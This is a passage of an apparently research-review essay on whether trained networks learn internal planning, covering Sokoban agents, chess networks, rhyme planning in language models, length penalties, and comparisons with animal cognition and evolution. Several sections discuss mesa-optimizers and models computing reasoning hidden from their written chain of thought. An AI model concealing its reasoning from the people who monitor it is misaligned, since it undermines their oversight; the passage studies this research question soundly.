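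Experiments by Jenner and colleagues confirmed this. They replaced the activations on the square of the player's second move with those from a slightly altered board. On average, this reduced the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. Replacing the activations on the most influential unrelated square had less than a third of the effect, on the scale they used. A probe identified the square of the second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network. They also found an attention head, one of the units that pass information between squares, that often carried information from the later move's square to the earlier one's.

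Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles that each had two roughly equal first moves. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. A comparison would have this effect, but so would two separate processes that each support a move, because the network's move probabilities must add up to 100 percent. If two moves have equal weight and an intervention halves the weight of one, the probability of the other rises from 50 to 67 percent. The result is better evidence that the network follows two lines side by side than that it compares their outcomes.

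Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. These signs were weak at that distance, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Different attention heads mattered for checkmates than for other tactics, and their importance depended on which moves landed on the same square. This looks more like a set of specialized routines than a general search procedure.

Look-ahead does not always determine the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified the move the same network ranked highest after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed the usual signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its late layers were increasingly biased toward safe play. Most of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network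 usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. Counteracting this bias recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. A network can therefore contain something like a planner and still act on a heuristic.

### Search programs written by engineers

Leela's network also learned from a hard-coded search. Its training data recorded how often a tree search had tried each move, so gradient descent favored networks that reproduced in one pass what the search had found in many steps. The data did not include those steps, so training had to produce a method for reaching the same answers. Still, the Sokoban agents are better evidence that reward alone can produce a planner, because they had no search program to imitate.

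Other chess networks that play well with almost no search were trained in a similar way. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), they all learned by imitating a stronger but slower teacher. One of them, from Ruoss and colleagues' *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), is rated 2895 against people online but 2299 in a tournament against other programs. It still relies on a little hard-coded search, since a program uses it to score the position after every legal move and then picks the move with the best score.

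Strong play of this kind may depend heavily on familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss and colleagues' network falls toward amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. A general search procedure should cope better, since the pieces still move the same way. But an internal search could also fail if it misjudged unfamiliar positions, and Jenner and colleagues think this network may have learned to look ahead.

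A simple search program can also make up for what a network fails to do internally. A second output of Leela's network estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 percent of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, this estimate was higher after the right move than after the wrong move the network chose. A program that compared the two estimates would have corrected those choices.

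More extensive search can do better, but it takes longer. On the hardest Sokoban levels, a tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 percent in 10 hours, while a larger DRC on its own solved 80 percent in less than 48 minutes. In terms of Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, a search program supplies optimization at run time that gradient descent would otherwise have to build into the network. Including one may reduce the pressure toward internal search, unless developers also train the network to imitate its results, as Leela's developers did.

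### Planned words in language models

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, but some words depend on what comes later. Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans forward when an internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words leading up to the future word. They require both for latent planning, which a model does without writing the plan down.

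Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", it has to represent "accountant" first. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". When they removed the features representing the planned word, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". Strengthening these features often corrected the models' mistakes.

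This is good evidence that a future word can affect an earlier one, but the plan covers only two words. The model needs to find the most likely noun and match the article to it. The test doesn't require it to compare "accountant" with "bookkeeper" and choose the one that leads to a better sentence.

Rhyming couplets involve longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen describe *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given a first line about seeing a carrot and having to grab it, the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" that influenced the whole line. When they changed it, the model wrote a different final word and adjusted the words before it to fit. This result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. In their own experiments, however, the larger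 Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half of the time but showed little sign of backward planning.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily a probe can mislead researchers about planning. The study tested models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line took on the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Those two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they were still relying on that word while writing the second line.

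Size alone does not explain the difference. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that the smaller Gemma2 9B has a feature for words rhyming with "night" that is also active at the end of a couplet's first line, but not at the end of its second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the end of the first line. Changing the rhyme at that point worked in the Gemma model but not in the Llama model.

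A transformer can look back at the rhyme word whenever it needs to, so it gains little from choosing an ending early unless the rest of the line has to lead up to that ending. Even in Gemma-3-27B, the experiments found only a representation of the rhyme at the line break. The rhyme limits how the line can end but does not specify the steps toward that ending. None of these experiments shows a language model internally comparing several possible lines and choosing the best.

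### Whether these tasks favor planning

All three tasks have several of the properties that seem to favor planning in animals.

| | Sokoban | Chess | Rhyming couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information about what lies ahead** | The whole board is visible | The whole board is visible | The first line sets the rhyme |
| **Alternatives** | Several routes and pairings of boxes with targets | Many legal moves and replies | Many possible rhymes and lines |
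| **Change** | New layouts but no opponent | New positions and an opponent | New first lines but no opponent |
| **Irreversible errors** | One push can ruin a level | One move can lose the game | Written words stay, but another rhyme may still fit |
| **Strongest internal evidence** | Rival routes, of which one wins | Look-ahead along one or two lines | A future word that shapes earlier ones |

The evidence of search is strongest in Sokoban, which has no opponent, so search does not require a changing opponent. Mugan and MacIver likewise expected planning to be useful in new surroundings even when nothing moves. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player.

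The match is still weak support for the biological theory. Researchers chose Sokoban because it is a standard test of planning, and Jenner and colleagues selected chess positions that were hard to judge without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. To show that the properties in the table matter, researchers would have to search equally hard for planning in tasks that lack them.

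None of the studies discussed here both varied training diversity and measured internal planning. Guez and colleagues came closest by training networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 Sokoban levels, but they measured performance on new levels rather than internal planning. With 10,000 training levels, the standard DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller DRC, the gap was 33.5 points. Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, found that wider networks memorized more. The standard DRC also does about three times as much computation per move as the smaller one, which may have helped it learn a general method.

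Later researchers found plans in DRCs trained on the largest set. They could apply the same probes and interventions to networks trained on the smaller sets, but any weaker plans they found might reflect poor learning of the game rather than reliance on stored solutions. Networks trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on their own training levels, probably because a small set contains fewer easy levels from which to learn the basics. Comparing networks with similar success rates on their training levels would reduce this problem.

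There is more evidence on the amount of training. Bush and colleagues tested a DRC at every million steps up to 50 million and found that it began to benefit from waiting as its plans became readable. In the networks that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024, most of this benefit appeared within 70 million steps. It then grew slightly on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the decline on medium levels occurred because the agent had become better at delaying its moves when it needed to, which would leave less for a forced wait to improve. The decline might otherwise suggest a shift toward habit, as in animals after long practice.

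### Memory and written reasoning

A network can look ahead without storing anything between moves. Jenner and colleagues used a version of Leela's network that received only the current position, so all of its look-ahead had to fit within 15 layers. The DRC has nine layers of computation per move but carries the results into the next move, so waiting five steps adds 45 layers of computation on the same plan.

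Many Sokoban levels do not require memory carried from one step to the next. Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC whose memory they reset at every step, and it still solved about 95 percent of ordinary levels. They built their medium set from levels that this network had failed to solve in ten attempts. Memory therefore matters most in a minority of difficult levels, where the network needs more than one step to work out a plan.

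A transformer's memory is different in that, when the model writes a new word, it can look back at the activations from earlier words but cannot revise them. A rhyme chosen at the line break can therefore last until the end of the line. If the choice is poor, the model has to compute another at a later word.

A transformer also cannot keep a random choice hidden for long. Suppose a model has to pick a random number, output a scrambled version of it, and reveal the original later. A recurrent network with a source of random numbers can keep the original in its memory. A transformer's activations depend only on the text so far, so unless that text contains the original number, the transformer would have to unscramble the version it output.

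Writing out its reasoning gives a model a memory that it can add to and use in later steps. On a Sokoban level, for example, it might write that pushing the left box first would block the corridor, then try the right box. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans to the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose reasoning ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning. The written reasoning can contain several options, predictions about them and a choice. This is search, but it happens over many passes through the network, and each pass may only suggest a move or judge the previous one.

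Engineers and training both contribute to this kind of search. Engineers give the model room to write and they reward correct answers, but they do not program it to list alternatives at a certain point or to give up on a plan that fails. The model can learn these steps from human-written text, and reinforcement learning makes them more frequent if they lead to correct answers. AlphaZero's tree search, by contrast, is entirely hand-coded. In an intermediate case, a model writes 100 answers and a separate, hand-coded program selects the best one.

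Whether a model that searches in text is a mesa-optimizer depends on what counts as the system. A single pass through the network may contain no search, but the network and its text together can search among options. The DRC also spreads its search over several passes and keeps partial results between them, and it would be odd to exclude text only because people can read it. As with text, engineers gave the DRC its memory for each square and its several rounds of computation per move, but in both cases training produced the procedure that uses the memory. However, finding search in written reasoning does not show that the same network would search without writing.

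Written reasoning can also look like search when the model isn't searching. A model might settle on an answer early and then write about alternatives because such passages were common in its training data. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the text, as Bush and colleagues did on activations. Suppose a model solving a maze writes that the left path is blocked, and an experimenter changes this to say that it is open. If the model was comparing paths in its text, it should now reconsider the left one. The experimenter should change the evaluation rather than the conclusion, because the model could copy an altered conclusion into its answer. The maze should not be in the model's input at that point, because the model could check the altered statement against it and reject the statement.

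## Brain costs and compute penalties

A model that reasons in text does more computation the more it writes, and its developers can reduce its reward for each extra word. Thinking also uses an animal's energy and time. If these demands helped determine which animals plan and which rely on habit, penalties on computation during training might help predict which networks search.

### What brains and learning cost

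*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of its energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of energy use at 3 to 4 percent in most mammals and about 8 percent in monkeys and apes. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* estimates that a child's brain at its peak uses glucose at a rate equal to 66 percent of the body's resting metabolism. Between infancy and puberty, the body grows more slowly when the brain needs more glucose.

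Learning has further costs. Biologists distinguish constitutive costs, which an animal bears just for having the ability to learn, from operating costs, which arise only when it learns. Inexperienced animals also make mistakes. Bumblebees, for example, need practice to handle a new kind of flower properly.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, measured this cost in fruit flies from Kawecki's selection experiment. The flies came from lines selected for 57 generations for remembering which fruit had been bitter. They had to learn something new every day for 24 days, because the researchers added quinine to the pineapple one day and to the orange the next. The researchers probably also kept them short of food overnight. Other flies from the same lines lived under the same conditions but without quinine.

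From about the twelfth day, the selected flies that had to keep learning laid progressively fewer eggs than those that did not. Quinine had no such effect on unselected flies, which showed no detectable learning in this test, so the stress of tasting it does not explain the decline. Learning may have used energy that would otherwise have gone into eggs, or the constant reversals may have left the flies with conflicting memories that made it harder to decide where to lay. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, larvae from the selected lines competed less well for food, a disadvantage they had whether or not they were using their ability to learn.

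Later genetic studies have not found a consistent trade-off. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, crossed 12 inbred lines of flies in every combination. They found that learning had no significant genetic correlation with resistance to infection or with larval growth and survival on poor food. But with only 12 lines, the estimates were imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between learning and larval survival ran from −0.50 to 0.64, which is compatible with a substantial trade-off or none.

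Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, tested parasitic wasps after ten generations of selection for fast learning. The selected wasps did not differ significantly from unselected ones in lifespan, fat reserves, size or number of offspring. When selection stopped, their learning advantage shrank but was still clear 22 generations later. Liefting and colleagues interpret the slow decline as a sign of a small constitutive cost. They measured lifespan and fertility in wasps that did not have to learn, so these tests could not detect an operating cost.

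Studies even disagree about whether better learning goes with a shorter or a longer life. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that long-lived flies learned almost 40 percent less well early in life. Khan, Lkhagva and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic association of intelligence with longevity in Drosophila melanogaster*, bred one group of flies for good memory of odors and another for poor memory. After 12 generations, males with good memories lived 64 percent longer than males with poor memories, and females lived 68 percent longer. Breeding from flies that fail a memory test could also select for poor general health, which may explain part of this gap. Better learning can therefore come with a shorter life, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the population and its conditions.

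### Fixed computation in a network

In an ordinary transformer, a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) takes about the same amount of computation whatever the task. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, whether it is recalling a capital city or comparing two chess moves. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.5, one of the models in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion per token. This reduces the computation for every token, but easy tokens still take about as much as hard ones.

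The usual loss function measures only the quality of the output, so it doesn't penalize computation. This fits Ku and colleagues' suggestion that using context may carry almost no penalty for a transformer that already has the ability. Search still has the indirect drawback that Vendrov described, since it uses steps that could improve a direct response. Developers pay for computation, but this expense affects a network's training only if they turn it into a limit or a penalty.

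They can do this in several ways, which resemble different costs in animals.

| Pressure | What it restricts | Does thinking longer cost more? | Closest counterpart in animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model size | Number of weights | No | Limited brain tissue |
| Weight penalty | Size of the weights | No | None that is close |
| Limited depth | Consecutive steps before an output | No, until the limit | A deadline, such as an approaching predator |
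| Charge for length or delay | Tokens or time used | Yes | Energy for extra brain activity, or lost time |

Hubinger and colleagues expect a tight limit on model size to favor compressed policies, which could include mesa-optimizers. But they also think a larger model is more likely to contain one, because it can represent more algorithms. The effect of weight penalties is uncertain because, as Vendrov noted, small weights need not amount to a short description.

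A limit on depth rules out some searches but does not penalize shorter ones. Memory loosens the limit by letting a network continue computing over more steps. The Sokoban agents that walked in circles before touching a box used their memory this way, although the extra moves lowered their score.

### Short descriptions and short computations

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing description length favors mesa-optimizers, while penalizing computing time disfavors them. The first claim follows from their compression argument. The second reflects that searching takes longer than retrieving a stored response, so a penalty on running time pushes the base optimizer to do the work in advance and store the results as heuristics.

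Suppose a network must solve 1,000 mazes, each with 20 junctions that have two exits. Storing every turn takes 20,000 bits, and recalling a route takes one step. A search program takes 4,000 bits but runs for 500 steps. Search therefore saves 16,000 bits and adds 499 steps, so its total penalty is lower if the penalty per step is less than about 32 times the penalty per bit. This comparison omits the memory needed to recognize each maze, which would increase the penalty for storing routes.

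The two penalties are harder to separate in a real network. A program can run a loop a million times from a few characters of code, but a transformer's forward pass has no such loop. Each further step of a search needs another layer with its own weights, so a longer computation also needs a longer description. The DRC in the Sokoban studies is closer to a program because it reuses the same layers, and a model that reasons in text reuses all its weights for every token. If the hypothesis is right, a preference for short descriptions should favor search more in networks that can reuse their weights.

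Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture that, among Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates), neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest consecutive steps can be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit without loops has to lay out every repetition separately, so a repeated search doesn't take fewer gates just because it can be described briefly. They call the conjecture speculative, and a trained network is rarely the smallest one that could do its task.

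### What a brain's energy budget resembles

An animal's energy budget limits both the size of its brain and how active the brain can be. About 70 percent of the energy used by the brain's gray matter goes to signaling between neurons, the activity that carries out computation, but most brain activity continues at rest. Jamadar and colleagues report that concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 percent. Since the brain accounts for about a fifth of resting metabolism, that increase is about 1 percent of the body's total. A human brain at rest therefore uses much more energy than solving a problem adds.

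Even a small increase in energy use can matter when food is scarce. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) points out that 20 days of constant concentration would use an extra day's worth of the brain's energy. Natural selection also seems to have restricted brain activity. Neurons fire about four times a second on average. They would transmit the most information at about 250 times a second, and the most information per unit of energy at fewer than ten. The 5 percent figure therefore describes thinking in a brain that already uses energy sparingly.

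Species also differ in how far they can cut the brain's energy use. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* notes that vertebrates cannot reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation, so this energy use is largely fixed. Fruit flies, by contrast, can stop forming an energy-intensive type of long-term memory when they are short of food, according to research that Liefting and colleagues cite.

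The need to save energy can also favor planning when movement takes a lot of effort. People spend longer planning actions that are more physically demanding, which fits the orangutan study's prediction about travel that uses a lot of energy. The counterpart in training would be a penalty for actions, which could lead a network to compute more before acting.

The biology of brain energy supports more than one prediction about networks. A limit on brain tissue resembles a limit on model size, which might favor a compact search procedure over a large store of responses, unless the search needs more tissue. A limit on neural activity resembles a penalty on computing time, which should favor habits. Neither limit directly restricts description length, because a short genome can build a large brain.

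### Training models to reason briefly

Developers of reasoning models often penalize computing time so that the models don't write more than they need to. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts a small amount. More flexible methods vary the penalty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one called the Adaptive Length Penalty. The model tries each problem several times, and the penalty per token is larger for problems it often solves. This encourages short answers to easy problems and allows longer reasoning on hard ones.

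The table's figures for the smaller model come from *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), and those for the larger model come from *Length Value Model* (2026).

| Model and test | Accuracy and tokens without a length penalty | Accuracy and tokens with one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.9%, 78 tokens | 35.6%, 29 tokens |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM-Hard (less like its training data) | 15.3%, 97 tokens | 8.1%, 40 tokens |
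| Llama-3.2-1B, MultiArith (similar to its training data) | 97.8%, 41 tokens | 83.9%, 18 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 60.0%, 6,595 tokens | 51.3%, 5,599 tokens |

The small model lost accuracy because the charge made wrong answers worthwhile. Each token subtracted 0.005 points. On the GSM8K figures, its average reward rose from

0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

to

0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

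It therefore scored higher while solving fewer problems. With a penalty below about 0.0037 per token, the longer answers would have scored higher. This calculation ignores a second training term, which kept the model close to its original behavior.

For the larger model, a 15 percent cut in length came with a loss of almost nine percentage points in accuracy. The measurements followed different protocols, so the comparison is approximate. When the researchers steered the original model toward shorter answers without retraining, it scored 54.2 percent with 5,611 tokens. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from other changes the penalty made to the model, as well as from the shorter reasoning.

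*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that stronger length penalties also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. Early in training, longer answers tended to be wrong more often, so shortening them did little harm. That relationship weakened as training continued, which suggests that the model had less unnecessary text left to remove. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) reports that a length penalty can eventually dominate training and gradually lower accuracy.

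The results are better when the model can already solve the problems easily. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could still answer school mathematics problems after its reasoning had shrunk by 90 percent, and sometimes it wrote no reasoning at all. A 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its answers much less. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) used an adaptive penalty and found that models mainly dropped repeated checks and stopped sooner once they had the right answer. It trained them only on mathematics, but the effect carried over to science questions and programming.

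Adaptive penalties thus encourage something like the part-time planner in Mugan and MacIver's simulations, which relied on habits except where planning was useful.

### What happens to the search

A model might give a shorter answer because it stopped searching and started guessing, kept searching but dropped unnecessary steps, stored more solutions in its weights, or moved some of the search from the text into its activations. Accuracy and token counts give only partial evidence about which of these happened.

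The small Llama model probably stopped doing some useful reasoning, since its accuracy fell on every test. It lost 14 percent of its correct answers on MultiArith, 34 percent on GSM8K and 47 percent on GSM-Hard. This pattern does not show that training had moved solutions into the weights. Greater reliance on stored responses would produce it, because they help most on familiar problems, but so could differences in difficulty, because the familiar problems were also easier and needed fewer steps.

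The adaptive penalty removed repeated checks, which is better evidence of shortened search. But a model can write a check after it has settled on an answer, so removing that text may leave its actual search unchanged. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that suggests search queries, notes that a very short answer may mean either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input. Under a constant penalty, this model went through a stage of giving direct predictions with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, its suggestions became less well grounded in the input.

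Shorter reasoning can even raise accuracy without improving the search. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of controlling length in three models. The accuracy of a single answer peaked at an intermediate length, while the accuracy of the most common answer kept rising as the models wrote more. Longer reasoning also made individual answers more scattered, so a model with a moderate length penalty might do better on a single attempt because its answers vary less.

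Models can also compute things they do not write down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) added the same irrelevant filler tokens to the input for every question. The filler improved performance, apparently because it let the models do more computation. *Reading Between the Dots* found that filler helps only if it comes after the question, and that training Kimi K2.5 to reason in text did not appear to change how the model encodes this hidden computation.

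These experiments show that search could continue out of sight, but they don't show that a length penalty causes this. A per-token penalty applies to filler as much as to meaningful words, so it discourages hidden computation that needs extra tokens. It doesn't penalize computation within a single forward pass, but the number of layers limits that computation. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) suggests that such limits can be restrictive. It studied a model trained to reason in hidden states, on problems where each step depends on the one before. On short problems, the intermediate results were detectable in the model's activations. On longer ones, the model compressed the calculation into a few late steps or lost the step-by-step pattern.

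Maze tests could help distinguish these possibilities. If a model has stored routes, it should do well on mazes from its training and badly on new ones. If it has moved its search into its activations, it should do well on both, and researchers should be able to redirect it by altering the path represented there, as Bush and colleagues did with Sokoban agents. If it has only shortened its written search, altering the remaining text should still change its route.

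The results with length penalties fit the hypothesis that penalizing time discourages search, at least when the search is written out. They provide less support for the idea that training replaces the search with good heuristics, since accuracy often fell. The small Llama model had only 50 training steps to learn any replacements. These models had also learned to reason before the penalty was introduced, whereas the hypothesis is about which algorithms training produces in the first place.

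Researchers could test this more directly by training DRCs on Sokoban from random weights, letting each network choose how many rounds of computation to run before a move, and varying the penalty per round between networks. If the hypothesis is right, networks with higher penalties should represent shorter or fewer plans, even when they solve the same share of their training levels.

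## One fitness score per organism, one gradient per parameter

Penalizing computation changes a system's score, but the score improves later systems only if it affects the parts that produced it. Working out which parts caused a good or bad result is the problem of credit assignment. Natural selection has very little information for this, because each organism produces one number, its count of surviving offspring, whereas backpropagation, the standard way to compute a neural network's gradient, produces a separate number for every weight.

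### How each process assigns credit

Consider a network with two weights in a row. It multiplies its input by the first weight, which is 1, and the result by the second, which is 3. An input of 2 gives an output of 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16. Backpropagation works backward from the output:

1. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8, so a higher output would reduce the error.
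2. The second weight multiplies a value of 2, so its slope is −8 × 2 = −16.
3. The value that enters the second weight has a slope of −8 × 3 = −24. The first weight multiplies an input of 2 to produce that value, so its own slope is −24 × 2 = −48.

Both weights should rise, and a small change to the first has three times the effect of the same change to the second. The same procedure works for a billion weights and takes only about twice as much computation as producing the output.

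Suppose a random mutation raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.2. The output becomes 6.16 and the error falls to 14.7. The mutant does better, so selection keeps both changes, although the second was harmful. If the second weight had fallen by 0.4 instead, the error would have risen to 18.3, and selection would have discarded the useful change along with the harmful one.

Sexual reproduction reduces this problem because offspring inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, which can separate a useful mutation from a harmful one. But it also breaks up sets of genes that work well together. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer 2026) explains that this troubled Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics.

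The difficulty grows with the number of weights. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* analyzes a network whose weights all change at random by tiny amounts, with a standard deviation of σ, and which keeps a change only if the loss does not rise. If all N weights matter equally, each moves in the useful direction by an average of about 0.40σ/√N per attempt. Its random movement per attempt is about 0.71σ. Over T attempts the useful movement grows in proportion to T and the random movement in proportion to √T, so the useful movement catches up when

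T = πN

| Weights | Attempts before useful movement of each weight matches random movement | Average improvement compared with a gradient step of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 314 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 31,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 3.1 million | 0.04% |
| 1 billion | 3.1 billion | 0.001% |

These figures assume that the slopes stay the same throughout. Even while most individual weights drift, selection steadily lowers the loss by rejecting every change that raises it. A larger population helps, but not in proportion to its size. The best of 1,000 mutants improves on its parent about eight times as much as a single attempt does on average.

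Small advantages are also harder to see in small populations. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans and Witkowski, 2021) gives the example of two genomes whose numbers should fall by 7 and 10 percent. With ten copies of each, both fall to nine, but with 10,000 copies of each, the difference is easy to detect.

Gradients assign credit more precisely to weights than to moments in time. When a language model earns a single reward for a 1,000-token answer, the gradient gives a direction for changing every weight, but following it makes the whole answer more likely, including any mistakes. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists assigning credit to individual tokens as one of the difficulties of reinforcement learning. Animals get frequent feedback during life from taste, pain and failed movements. This feedback changes their brains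 but not the genes they pass on.

### Cheap heuristics and complex circuits

More detailed credit assignment makes it easier to build both stored responses and planners. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, either can result.

Better credit assignment lowers search's share of the total optimization if it acts like extra training on the same tasks, because the whole gain then goes into stored responses. It raises that share if it makes a searcher easier to build. In the worked example with 1,000 task instances, halving the part of the budget that a searcher uses would double the best amount of search to 100 bits per instance and raise search's share from 40 percent to two-thirds.

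The first case is plausible because gradient descent can improve thousands of narrow habits in a single step. When a batch of training data includes a rare chess trap, the gradient measures how each weight affects the network's response to it. Natural selection has trouble preserving an equally narrow habit, because the habit's small effect on survival is easily lost among other influences. An animal species that cannot acquire a good response to every situation has more to gain from planning than a network that can. Cruz found separate routines for different chess tactics, which is the sort of result we would expect if this explanation is right.

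The second case depends on reachability, Hubinger and colleagues' term for how hard it is for a base optimizer to find a particular algorithm. Gradient descent and genetic algorithms both search locally, moving in small steps between similar designs. If all the designs close to a planner perform badly, neither process may find it, however well the planner itself would perform. Both need a path to the planner along which performance rises nearly all the way. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this is a serious obstacle for mesa-optimizers, since much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps.

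Suppose a planner needs four parts: a map, a way to generate routes, a way to compare them, and a way to act on the result. If a random mutation has one chance in 1,000 of producing any given part, it has one chance in a trillion of producing all four at once. If each part is useful by itself, selection can keep each one as it appears, and about 4,000 mutations are enough.

Gradient descent can strengthen all four parts together, but it faces a similar obstacle. Suppose each part has a strength between 0 and 1, and the benefit is the product of the four strengths. When every strength is 0.01, the slope for each part is 0.01³, or one in a million, which the noise in a batch of data could easily hide. When every strength is 0.5, the slope is 0.125. Gradients therefore make progress much faster once strengthening a part brings a detectable benefit, but they help little before then.

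Both situations occur in the experiments on trained networks. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, easier tasks served as steps toward the 16-bit task. In Lange and Sprekeler's gambling task, the loss from one or two trials could keep networks from reaching a better strategy.

Complex features can also evolve through intermediate steps, as in experiments Grimmer cites where digital organisms first evolved simpler traits that were useful in themselves. Wright proposed that small, isolated populations can also drift by chance through poor designs and sometimes arrive near better ones. Critics have answered that natural populations rarely have the structure this requires. The random sampling of training data gives gradient descent a comparable source of noise, but it may not be enough to cross a wide gap.

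These differences weaken predictions from animals to networks in both directions. A task that favored planning in animals might produce good heuristics in a network instead, because they are so easy to train. Planning may also be uncommon in animals partly because blind variation seldom produces it, and gradient descent might produce it more often.

### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution also works on the genome, which holds much less information than a brain. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes the whole genome about 750 megabytes.

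Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome's capacity with the information in a complete wiring diagram of the brain. The brain has 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. Listing the targets of all 10¹⁴ connections (synapses) would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit on the genome's capacity the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, the genome must contain rules for growing a brain.

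The limit matters less for a tiny nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of every possible connection between these neurons would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits.

The number of synapses, however, is a poor measure of how much a brain knows. Byrnes corrected his essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, on this point after a reader raised it. A hundred trillion synapses arranged in a regular grid would store nothing. Some of the wiring may also be random. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) models a genome that sets only the probabilities of different connection strengths, so the same genome can produce many different brains. Byrnes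 still thinks people learn almost all their knowledge during life, even on very conservative assumptions about how much synapses store.

Zador instead concludes from the same numbers that most animal behavior comes from inborn wiring, and that the rules in the genome are good enough to produce it. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. If two animals reach the same adult level of performance, one that starts at 98 percent of that level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up.

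Inborn rules and learning often work together. The first time young rats explore outside the nest, their brains form a map of their surroundings. They are born with the tendency to form such maps but must learn what each one contains. A genome can therefore supply part of what a planner needs without specifying any particular place or route.

### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through a bottleneck. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, received the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, and restarted the large network from the reproduced weights. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times.

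| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small color photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10 percent on each task. In a video game, performance was nearly as good after about 3,500-fold compression. Larger networks don't necessarily need much larger genomes, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each label.

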